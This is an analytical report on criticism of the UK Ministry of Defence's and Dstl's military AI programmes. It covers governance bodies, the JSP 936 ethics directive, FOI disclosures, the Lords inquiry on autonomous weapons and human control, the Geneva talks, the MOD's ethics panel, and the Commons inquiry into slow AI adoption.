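# Outside criticism of Dstl and the UK Ministry of Defence's AI work

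## Who runs British defence AI, and who scrutinises it

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. It loosely describes artificial intelligence (AI) as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, and uses it for jobs such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance and picking out vehicles in drone video. Some of the underlying research comes from an MOD agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

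MPs and procurement specialists say the MOD adopts AI too slowly and lacks the people to do it. Peers, weapons-law experts and campaign groups say it is building AI for targeting without enough openness, human control or independent challenge. Both complaints could be true, since a department can be slow to field useful software and still test too little of what it fields. To judge either complaint, readers need to know which part of the ministry does what.

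### The bodies involved

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) gives AI "no single overall owner". Head office sets policy, mainly through the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit. The Army, Navy and Air Force pursue and use the forms of AI that suit their own work. The Army, for instance, runs Asgard, its part of the Digital Targeting Web programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons.

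The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which began operations in 2022, sits between policy and use. According to its own page, it provides common services and expertise to the rest of defence and develops projects itself, with a core team from the Ministry of Defence's digital, equipment and research organisations. The ministry's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* (August 2026) describes the DAIC as the department's "centre for AI delivery" and puts planned investment in AI capabilities at over £200 million.

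Dstl is older and much broader. The government created it in 2001, when it part-privatised the previous defence research agency. *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, Dstl's anniversary profile from 2026, puts its staff at about 4,800, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, and counts AI among more than twenty specialisms. In its accounts for 2024/25, Dstl (2025) gives its legal status as an executive agency, which means it has its own chief executive but remains part of the ministry.

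In AI, Dstl mostly builds prototypes with companies and universities and then tries them out with the armed services. Dstl's *AI and data science* describes a 2021 NATO exercise in which two Royal Navy ships carried AI software designed to detect a supersonic missile earlier and recommend responses to the crew. The same year, soldiers from an armoured infantry brigade used a planning tool that Dstl and the Army had developed with industry. Dstl staff watched how the soldiers used it, to learn what made them trust it. If a service adopts a prototype, that service becomes responsible for its use.

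Dstl also helped to write the MOD's internal guidance on AI ethics. This makes some sense, because few others in government understand the technology as well, but it means a body that builds the systems helped to shape the rules for building them. The current structure also puts little distance between research and delivery. The National Armaments Director Group, which the MOD established in March 2025, contains Dstl, the digital teams responsible for the DAIC and the organisation that buys equipment, and its stated purpose includes getting capabilities to the armed forces faster.

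### What the ministry has promised

The 2022 strategy aims to make British defence the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size in AI. It sets four objectives: to make the department "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British defence AI industry, and to shape global developments in line with democratic values. Critics hold the ministry to this language, citing "at pace and scale" if they think it slow and "trusted" if they think it secretive.

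A companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles:

- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
- **Responsibility:** it must be clear which humans answer for the outcomes and how they exercise control.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people must adequately understand the system and its outputs.
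- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge must actively reduce the risk of unintended bias or harm.
- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

These principles are broad enough that almost any project could claim to meet them. The Ministry of Defence turned them into duties more than two years later in JSP 936, a binding internal directive published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers research at every level of technical maturity, so it applies to Dstl as well as the armed forces.

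Under JSP 936, every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating of minor, moderate, major, severe or critical. The rating combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and it determines who must approve the project. The organisation running the project approves minor and moderate cases. Major cases go to department-wide bodies such as the committee that approves investments, and critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. This is a common way to manage risk, but it makes the level of approval depend on the team's confidence in its own safeguards.

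The directive also requires each major MOD organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have proper assurance, the testing and documentation that give grounds for trusting a system in its intended use. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board sends a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the same second most senior official.

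The testing duties are the most concrete part. Developers must define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, then show that it performs across them, including at their limits, and behaves safely outside them. For machine learning, they must keep training data separate from the data used to check the model. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new, in case the model has lost an earlier ability. Monitoring continues in service, and if the ethical risks become unacceptable, the organisation must halt development or use until it can manage them.

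The directive sets demanding requirements, but its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The note tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Every approval and assurance statement stays inside the ministry. The MOD argues that these steps assure ministers "and thereby" Parliament, but this means Parliament must rely on evidence it does not routinely see.

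Some of the oversight arrangements are now in place. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the first stage, and according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation has appointed its senior officer. In 2026 the DAIC published a practical handbook for applying JSP 936. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that the handbook includes templates and checklists for testing and documentation, but that the part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when he wrote.

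### Who does the scrutinising

Select committees of MPs or peers have the strongest formal position. They can summon witnesses and call for documents, and the government must reply to their reports in writing, but they cannot make the MOD act on them. Their members come from several parties, and what they press for depends on the inquiry. A Commons inquiry took up the slow adoption of AI and the shortage of skills, while a Lords inquiry took up AI in weapons. The MOD also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which could advise and challenge the ministry but not make decisions.

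Think tanks and policy analysts have expertise and some access, but no powers. Most accept that Britain should have military AI and argue about how. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the best-known British defence think tank, is close to the people it studies. At the event recorded in *Driving Defence Reform with the Newly Integrated UK National Armaments Director Group*, for example, RUSI hosted Andy Start, a senior MOD official, to explain the reorganisation. This closeness gives RUSI information and probably some shared assumptions. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, also support investment but want mandatory testing and transparency about how the MOD carries out its plans. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, so transparency is the harder part of their demand, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the tests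 happen.

Campaign groups and journalists depend heavily on documents requested under freedom of information (FOI) law, though public bodies may refuse requests on grounds such as national security. Drone Wars UK, which has followed this subject most persistently, opposes armed drones and autonomous weapons (broadly, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action). In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* to a Lords committee, its researcher Peter Burt described its work as research, education and campaigning. *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Donaldson, Connolly and colleagues, 2022) lists it on the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks new law on autonomy in weapons. Action on Armed Violence campaigns against the harm that weapons do to civilians. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), its director, Iain Overton, criticised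 secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. These commitments affect which projects the groups pick out and what they call them, but not the contents of documents that the MOD itself has released.

FOI requests can turn up small, useful facts. The journalist Richard Thomas used one to report, in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (November 2026), that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. That fits JSP 936, which excludes low-risk use of common office tools and makes users responsible for checking the output.

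Limits on disclosure are tighter for weapons and operations. Statewatch's *UK information tribunal dismisses Drone Wars appeal over British drone secrecy* covers a 2017 case about where British armed drones were in use. The tribunal accepted that disclosing this would probably make the armed forces less effective. More recently, the MOD refused to give Drone Wars UK or the national press any details of three AI programmes named Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon, according to the group's *Killing By Code*.

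### Criticism of Dstl itself

In 2018 Drone Wars UK published *Off the Leash*, a year-long study that was its first major criticism of British research into autonomous weapons. According to The Independent, the study accused the government of funding "killer robots" while publicly denying any plan to develop them. Its main example was Taranis, an experimental drone that could fly, plot a route and locate targets by itself. BAE Systems and the MOD had spent more than a decade and over £200 million on it. *Off the Leash* also singled out the Defence and Security Accelerator, the MOD's scheme for funding outside innovators. Taranis showed that the MOD was paying for much of the technology an autonomous weapon would need, but not whether it meant to build one, since locating a target is some way short of deciding to attack it.

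The 2022 strategy mentioned more than 200 AI research and development programmes without listing them, and Drone Wars UK asked for the list. The group's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023) reports that the MOD disclosed 73 projects and withheld other names on security grounds. The MOD also conceded that it had never held a list of 200. It had counted about 140 activities in 2019, across the front-line commands, Dstl and other organisations, and had estimated the rest.

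The 73 projects included a future combat aircraft, spy satellites and uncrewed submarines, as well as maintenance software and a virtual assistant for administration. Drone Wars UK judged the core of the list to be autonomous systems for the battlefield. Its director, Chris Cole, called the projects "the building blocks needed to produce killer robots in the near future" and said that the ministry was "crossing a line".

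As far as the published descriptions go, most of the projects were not Dstl's. Drone Wars UK described a dozen of the 73 individually and attributed one, Hydra, to Dstl. Hydra produced AI tools, developed with American partners, for recognising enemy vehicles in video from drones and ground robots. Operators could retrain the software while a swarm was in the air, and in May 2023 British, American and Australian units used a mixed swarm to detect, identify and track military targets. According to Dstl's own page, the laboratory also developed a second entry, SAPIENT, which lets networks of sensors make low-level decisions themselves. Others belonged to the services, such as an Air Force data-sharing network and a Navy drone squadron. Drone Wars UK did not break down the full 73 by owner, so Dstl's share could be larger.

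An MOD spokesperson said there was "no basis for these exaggerated claims", according to a Metro article reposted by Simpet Group. The spokesperson said that the MOD had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets would always have "context appropriate human involvement".

The critics and the MOD were partly arguing about different things. An autonomous weapon would need software that recognises vehicles from the air, so "building blocks" is fair in that sense, though the same software is equally useful in a system where a person takes every decision to fire. "In the near future" goes further than the evidence, because the published descriptions show no plan to remove the operator. The MOD denied intending to build the finished weapon, which does not answer a complaint about components. Its denial also depends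 on the phrase "fully autonomous", and the ministry has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon system.

Campaigners want the law to rule out a class of weapon, whereas the MOD later wrote in the cover note to JSP 936 that whether a system complies depends on "how it does it" rather than on what it does. The MOD also wrote that most concepts could probably be delivered ethically if teams follow the process. People who accept that view have little reason to stop research like Hydra early, while those who doubt it have good reason to object at that stage.

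Cole's complaint about secrecy is better supported. The strategy had acknowledged that public acceptance of military AI would require transparency, yet even a partial list came out only after an FOI request, which also revealed that the published figure was an estimate. Some of the press coverage then exaggerated the findings. Declassified UK wrote of more than 200 projects "to develop lethal weapons systems", which is wrong about both the number and the contents of the list. But it correctly reported that the MOD had not yet issued the detailed ethical rules it had promised, which came more than a year later in JSP 936.

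Dstl has not hidden the military purpose of this research, and the work has continued. Drone Wars UK's *UK military AI programmes* (2026) notes that little has emerged about Hydra since the 2023 trials. But Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, a related project with the Army that helps drones find and identify targets and that users can adapt to new targets within 24 hours.

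Even so, most scrutiny addresses the MOD as a whole. The 2026 list covers 26 programmes and marks only Hydra as Dstl's. One practical reason is that ministers answer to Parliament for the department and the services decide how to use what the laboratory hands over. The drawback is that outsiders tend to examine a system only once a service has adopted it, when Dstl and its partners have already built in their choices about data, testing and the operator's role.

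## The Lords inquiry into AI weapons and the MOD's ethics panel

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee to examine the ethics of developing and using autonomous weapons. According to Computer Weekly, the committee's remit included whether forces could use such weapons safely and reliably, whether the weapons might escalate conflicts, and whether they could comply with international law. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Courtney Bowman of Palantir, which makes data and targeting software for armed forces, and the strategist Kenneth Payne among the witnesses at one April session.

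The Lords committee's members included Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces. Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the committee came entirely from the political and security establishment and that its report was "hardly radical". That background makes the findings harder for the MOD to dismiss, because these peers wanted Britain to have military AI and still thought the ministry had fallen short.

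The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The peers agreed in principle with the MOD's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible", but their main finding was that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", as they wrote in their summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). The ministry had also presented itself as open about this work and willing to be challenged, but the peers had "not found this yet to be the case". They took their evidence before the MOD had published JSP 936.

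The Ministry of Defence replied two months later in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) and conceded little on openness. The committee had asked for annual figures on AI spending. The MOD answered that AI is usually one component of a larger programme, so its cost is hard to separate, as it would be for the AI in a smartphone. This is a fair objection to publishing a precise figure, but less so to publishing a rough one with the method explained. The committee also wanted the ministry to engage the public on autonomous weapons. The MOD pointed to its ethics panel, public events and contacts with civil society, and said that defence does not generally consult or poll the public.

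### Human control

The peers wanted the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and especially into selecting and attacking targets. The MOD agreed and committed to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". It also accepted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

"Context-appropriate" means that how and when humans are involved depends on the setting. The MOD said, for example, that a fast air-defence system or an engagement at sea might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a city. This is sensible enough, because a ship's crew may not have time to approve each interception of an incoming missile.

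The difficulty is that the MOD counts people as involved if they write the policy, test the system, train its operators, set its limits before use or investigate afterwards, even if they never deploy the weapon. A weapon could therefore select and strike a target without anyone deciding to do so at that moment, and the MOD could still describe it as under human control because people had set its limits earlier. The committee had singled out the moment of selection and attack, but neither it nor the MOD's reply set a minimum for human involvement at that point. The committee called human control "a difficult concept to define" and listed the things it depends on, such as the operator's training and where, when and for how long the system operates.

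The Lords debated the exchange in April 2024. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the official record, the defence minister promised that the MOD would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". Critics questioned whether meaningful control follows from such involvement. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had suggested the inquiry, objected in the debate that MOD policy lacked detail on where it drew the line.

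A person who approves every strike may still have little control. In an evidence session, the Bishop of Coventry suggested to witnesses that people can become over-reliant on what machines generate. The committee recommended training that would give operators the knowledge and confidence to override a system. The MOD accepted this but said operators would not need an engineer's understanding. It said it was exploring licences and regular re-certification for them.

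The committee also asked about the legal reviews required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The peers wanted the MOD to show Parliament that its reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for a fresh review. The MOD replied that it reviews weapons repeatedly during development, and that another review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed the weapon. It conceded that its process would have to adapt but named no threshold. This leaves a gap, because a system that learns in use can change without an update.

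### The argument over a definition

The MOD refused to define autonomous weapons, though the committee had proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous system, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous system has some decision-making power over functions such as identifying or intercepting a target. The peers argued that Britain could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks without such definitions. One witness, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, called the country "a bit of an international outlier" on this point but said it had made a good start on policy as a whole.

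During the inquiry the MOD had given mostly practical reasons. It said that the terms had acquired meanings beyond their literal sense and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date. According to Hansard, a peer who took the ministry's side in the debate also feared that a definition would leave out unforeseen developments. Lord Browne was unimpressed and, Hansard records, asked how the government could engage with regulating these weapons without "even provisional words with which to define" them. His argument was stronger, because the proposed definitions describe what a weapon does without mentioning any particular technology, and the MOD could revise them if they became outdated.

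The reply of February 2024 made a more political case, which comes down to three claims:

1. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worries the committee.
2. Many people in the debate would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems.
3. Such a ban would damage British defence at a dangerous time, with Russia at war in Ukraine and other potential adversaries more belligerent.

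The MOD is right that there is no legal vacuum. The law forbids attacks that do not distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever the weapon. But it does not settle how anyone can show, before a battle, that software will behave lawfully in one. The committee had heard "significant concerns" about this and asked for internationally agreed criteria. Although the MOD declines to define autonomous weapons at home, it seems to accept that the law needs some elaboration, since in March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft international articles on them, including measures to prevent those that by their nature could never be used lawfully.

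The ministry also has a point about what campaigners want, because a treaty would have to specify what it covers. But a definition does not commit a country to a ban, and the MOD acknowledged that the committee did not intend its definitions as a step towards one. The US Department of Defense has had a definition since 2012, yet the United States resisted binding rules at the Geneva conference of November 2026. Britain's refusal has not held back the campaign either, since most states at that conference initially backed treaty negotiations.

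Whether a ban would damage British defence depends on what it prohibits. The committee wanted to prohibit only systems that fail to comply with humanitarian law. Britain would lose nothing by agreeing to this if the law already rules these systems out, as the MOD says. If a ban would deprive Britain of weapons it wants, it must go further than existing law, and the MOD cannot also say that existing law covers everything the campaigners fear.

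The MOD responds that a badly drafted ban would cover too many weapons. The committee's definitions depend on what a system could do, so they might cover a weapon whose controls prevent it from ever acting autonomously. This is the ministry's strongest argument, and anyone drafting a treaty would have to address it. But it is an argument only against banning every weapon that meets the definition. A treaty could define the weapons broadly, prohibit some and allow others under conditions.

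The MOD added that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain responsible countries while ignoring the rules themselves. Russia's conduct in Geneva in 2026 does not fit the claim that adversaries would use these instruments, since Russia blocked the one under discussion. It is still plausible that adversaries would ignore the rules, and this is a reasonable ground for caution about a treaty that would bind only the states inclined to obey it.

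In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, critics said the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. That seems correct, at least on the definition.

### International rules and the Geneva conference

The committee called for swift agreement on "an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, with Britain as a leader in the effort. It did not insist on a treaty, and noted that some favoured non-binding measures. The MOD answered that existing law was an effective framework, but that Britain would stay active in the talks. It preferred to hold them in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

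The MOD cited as proof of leadership a statement with 51 other states, the draft articles, and its support for a new mandate for the expert group to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It had also proposed a document setting out agreed good practice and how humanitarian law applies. Britain was clearly taking part, but mostly to clarify law it already accepted. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The MOD offered a narrower commitment to keep "human political control" and to encourage other nuclear states to do the same.

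The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the CCW has 128 member states and that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Magnus Løvold (2026), who covers disarmament talks for Lex International, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states had even backed a one-year deadline.

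The CCW works by consensus, however, so one country can block any decision. The majority repeatedly weakened its text in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the final Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should have legal force.

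Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention Britain, so this account does not show how British diplomats argued. In 2025 the MOD said in *Laying the Groundwork* that it worked through the UN and elsewhere to advance norms on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The Geneva outcome suits that position fairly well, because talks continue in the forum Britain prefers and nothing commits it to a ban.

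It falls far short of the swift agreement the Lords wanted, and Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". But Britain probably could not have prevented the delay, because Russia's veto would have been just as effective even if the British government had led the campaign for a treaty.

### The ethics panel

The committee also had doubts about transparency and challenge in the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the MOD had set up in 2021. In the panel's terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence (2020) wrote that it needed to guide responsible innovation, demonstrate British values abroad, keep the trust of its industry partners and reflect the values of citizens. The panel was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on all the principles, policies and frameworks relevant to ethical AI in defence. According to its official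 MOD page, the panel was not a formal board within the department's governance.

The MOD's second permanent secretary was always to chair the panel. Paul Lincoln held that post in January 2024, when the Ministry of Defence (2024) published a list of members. They included Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics; Merel Ekelhof, a former UN researcher on autonomy who was on exchange at the Pentagon's AI centre; and Nick Colosimo, an engineer at BAE Systems, which builds weapons for the MOD. The ministry called this an "independent expert panel", but the panel as a body was not independent of the MOD, even though some members were.

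JSP 936 made the chair's position more awkward, because the second permanent secretary also rules on critical-risk projects and receives the yearly assurance statements. The official whose judgements most needed outside challenge was therefore running the meetings. But a chair of that rank gave the outside members direct access to someone who could act on their advice.

The MOD says the panel was "instrumental" in developing the ministry's five ethical principles. The panel also advised on the 2022 strategy, reviewed draft policy and discussed case studies. In September 2023 it discussed a study by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, which looked at how three current MOD research projects had tried to apply the principles. Of all this work, that discussion was closest to the practical review the Lords had in mind.

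The peers asked the MOD to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. They also wanted the panel to examine how the principles apply in armed conflict and in autonomous weapons. The ministry promised to release the minutes of the first six meetings, and its official page now carries minutes and terms of reference. The published minutes leave out some names. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025), for example, lists several officials only by job title, including an AI scientist from Dstl and a senior legal adviser. Civil servants often withhold junior colleagues' names, and the omissions remove little of substance.

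The MOD replied that the panel's remit already covered conflict and autonomous weapons. If so, the panel needed the chance to use that remit more than it needed a wider one. The MOD's examples of the panel's work did not name any weapons, and the ministry was still considering how far independent experts could look at sensitive cases.

The panel also met less often than planned. The MOD intended quarterly meetings, which would have meant 16 to 20 by the end of 2025, depending on when in 2021 the count begins, but it labelled the December 2025 meeting the eleventh. Six meetings had taken place by September 2023. The panel then met four more times by February 2025, close to the planned rate, in a period that coincided with the Lords' criticism and the drafting of JSP 936. The next meeting was ten months later. Advisers who meet that rarely can comment on a policy but cannot follow a project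 while its designers are still making choices.

In 2026 the MOD replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) links the change to the pressure for speed, noting that ministers had exempted a new £100 million AI taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls. Drone Wars UK remarked that experts were "apparently being preferred to ethics". This infers a lot from the new body's name, since it could include ethicists and could prove more independent than the old panel.

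The lack of meetings is a stronger reason for criticism. The MOD reportedly said in November 2026 that the new group had not yet met. If that is right, and the old panel did not meet again after December 2025, the ministry had gone about a year without a meeting of either body.

In response to these criticisms, the MOD can point to *Laying the Groundwork*, its 2025 report on putting JSP 936 into practice. The report records the appointment of senior officers who, according to UK Defence Journal, now oversee compliance with the ethical principles. When the Lords took evidence, the MOD had the principles but had only promised rules. The finding that aspiration had outrun reality is now less true of the ministry's internal procedures than it was in 2023.

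The report is much weaker evidence of independent challenge, because the MOD wrote it and the officers work for the organisations whose projects they oversee. The report also presents the ethics panel as a source of expert scrutiny, but the MOD replaced the panel the following year.

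## The Commons inquiry into slow adoption and skills shortages

The Lords committee thought the MOD was taking too little care with AI in weapons. Two weeks after it reported, the Commons Defence Committee opened an inquiry into a nearly opposite worry, that little of the AI the ministry talked about was reaching the armed forces. A sub-committee led by the Labour MP Emma Lewell-Buck took the evidence. To avoid repeating the Lords' work, it did not examine the ethics of AI weapons.

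The sub-committee held its hearings in February and March 2024, but the July general election came before it could report. A new Defence Committee finished the work from the same evidence and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025. The report took account of later documents such as JSP 936, but its witnesses had described the ministry as it stood in early 2024.

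The committee's central finding was a "say-do gap". The MOD said AI would change warfare but still treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". Witnesses knew of few AI applications that had moved from small trials into regular use. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted the number of policy speeches mentioning AI with the very small number of contracts. The 2022 strategy also required every major part of defence to respond within six months, either with its own AI plan or by giving AI a prominent place in other plans. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy had written a roadmap but not released it.

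Some of the evidence came from Palantir, Anduril and Faculty AI, which would each gain if the MOD bought more AI. But anyone can check which plans the services have published, and James Cartlidge, then procurement minister, conceded that the MOD was not yet at "the highest level of AI preparedness" throughout.

The MPs also struggled to see what the ministry was doing. Lewell-Buck told the Commons that "we still do not have a clear picture" of it, in an exchange reproduced in Lewis's *Defence Ministry Defence Artificial Intelligence*. Secrecy may therefore explain part of the gap, since MPs could hear the speeches but could not see every project. Britain looks slow mainly in comparison with the United States, China and Ukraine. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, cited an estimate that it invests twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany.

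### Why prototypes stalled

Witnesses agreed that public-sector rules kept MOD salaries for AI specialists well below the market rate. Defence companies often paid uncompetitive salaries too, because they bid against each other on price. The MOD answered that a new pay framework offered the median private-sector rate and could add up to £18,000 a year in some grades. This would help the MOD recruit typical specialists, but the best AI engineers earn far more than the median.

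Military careers are another obstacle, because they reward people for rising slowly through the ranks. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought it hopeless to recruit people at 16 and expect them to spend 20 years on military pay "while becoming a global expert in AI". Witnesses preferred secondments, reservists and spells of four to six years for people from industry. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, said his postgraduates often took well-paid civilian jobs that let them work flexibly and publish their research. Many people who study or work on AI in Britain are foreign nationals, who can be hard to place on sensitive projects.

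According to the research institute RAND Europe, Dstl and the DAIC held most of the MOD's technical knowledge, while the people who decided what to buy worked in the front-line commands. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital course that at that point included one session on AI. The DAIC was poorly placed to fill this gap in knowledge. Its head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier, and industry witnesses were unsure where it was based.

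Data were another weakness. Machine learning usually needs large sets of labelled examples, and the MOD admitted in its own strategy that its data were "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". Contractors and allies held some of the useful data. Labelling sensitive images is also expensive because it requires people with security clearance. One alternative is to use artificial examples, known as synthetic data, but these help only if they closely resemble real ones.

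Developers also need secure computers for working with classified data. The MOD missed the strategy's deadline of the end of 2022 for providing cloud computing at the Secret level. The second permanent secretary, Paul Lincoln, said that a Secret cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but he did not say what it offered people developing AI. The committee also cited an index that ranked Britain 17th of 62 countries for AI infrastructure, but it covers the whole economy, so the missed deadline is better evidence about the MOD.

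The way the MOD bought equipment made all this worse. Its standard cycle runs from concept through assessment, demonstration and manufacture to service and disposal, which suits a ship that changes slowly over decades. Software companies instead release a basic product, see how people use it and keep improving it. Stringer said that the enemy learns to defeat a battlefield drone within a few weeks, so a force that fixes its specifications years ahead cannot keep up. The MOD also tended to settle technical details too early, which left suppliers little room to propose AI solutions.

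Slow buying is hardest on small firms, which Soare said made up 75–80 per cent of the AI sector. Fewer than one start-up in five lasted four years. A large contractor can survive a long negotiation and already has security-cleared staff and approved computer systems, whereas a start-up may run out of money before it gets either. The MOD paid for prototypes, but very few of the small companies that won grants from its Defence and Security Accelerator went on to sell at scale. Keith Dear, another witness, complained that the ministry's vague demands encouraged "PowerPoint deep" sales pitches.

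Of these causes, the separation between the experts and the buyers probably did the most harm. Britain could already produce prototypes, and better pay and data would improve them, but it lacked people with both the knowledge to recognise a good one and the authority to buy it.

The committee also wanted cultural change, including more comfort with risk. It said that JSP 936 gave detailed guidance on managing risk but made little mention of pace, so MPs were criticising the kind of rules whose absence had troubled the Lords. James Black of RAND Europe told the MPs that defence has good reasons, including safety, to be more cautious than a software company. Soare said that excessive caution also reduces military capability. Both points are sound, but they apply to different software, because a mistake in a maintenance schedule wastes money while one in target recognition can kill people. Because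 the committee had set ethics aside, it could urge the MOD to learn from the technology industry's "fail fast" habits without working out where failure would be unacceptable.

### What the MOD did next

The Defence Committee published the government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, on 4 April 2025. Because the complaint was that the MOD's actions did not match its words, its later actions are a better test than its reply.

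Several of these actions appear in ministers' written answers, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025) and *Defence* (2025). Others appear in the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Secretaries of State for Business and Trade* (2025) and in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

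| What the committee wanted | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A map of skills gaps, and proper careers for AI specialists | In 2025 the MOD was offering AI training to all staff, according to Parallel Parliament. CSIS describes a skills framework still under construction and a head of AI profession still only planned. |
| Progress on secure computing | Parallel Parliament records a contract with Google, announced by October 2025, to provide a Secret cloud for at least five years. |
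| Easier access to defence data for small firms | Cole and Wilkinson report a deal of August 2026 that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This does not open up the MOD's own data. |
| Faster procurement, with regular upgrades | CSIS reports a three-month route for software and AI, open since April 2026. |
| A fund to turn successful prototypes into equipment in service | CSIS reports a new innovation body with £400 million a year. Ministers had not settled the scope of a separate AI fund by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. |
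| Fewer barriers to smaller suppliers | Ministers promised £2.5 billion of extra spending with smaller firms by 2028, according to the Business and Trade Committee. CSIS counts British small and medium firms as half the suppliers on a £900 million AI framework. |

The MOD has made the most progress on money and process, and the least on people. In its 2022 strategy, it promised a head of AI profession to recruit specialists, keep them and give them a career. It appointed someone to lead on AI talent and skills in June 2024, but the head of profession post, which sounds more senior, was still only planned four years after the strategy. One appointment costs little, so a lack of money does not explain the delay.

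The MOD had promised to set out its detailed spending in a Defence Investment Plan by autumn 2025, but the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2026) pointed out in March that it had still not done so. The delay also held up a decision on the scope of the AI fund. The plan has since been published, with a target of spending 10 per cent of the equipment budget on new technologies. AI is only one of these, so the MOD could meet the target without buying much of it.

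The Ministry of Defence accepts that it has further to go. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, which it wrote after the government's 2025 defence review, calls for "an urgent and decisive step change". The MPs had asked for specific actions and ways to measure them, which another call for urgency does not provide.

### Why faster buying is not enough

CSIS compares the new three-month route with an earlier average of six and a half years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because large contracts include complicated equipment that the new route does not handle. Even so, the reform directly addresses the committee's complaint about speed.

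But buying AI quickly does not make it easier to maintain. A model can become less accurate as conditions move away from its training examples, which engineers call drift, and an enemy can cause this deliberately by changing how it behaves. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service. It adds that the MOD's standard contract terms deal with patents, designs and technical documents, but do not properly cover training data or a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

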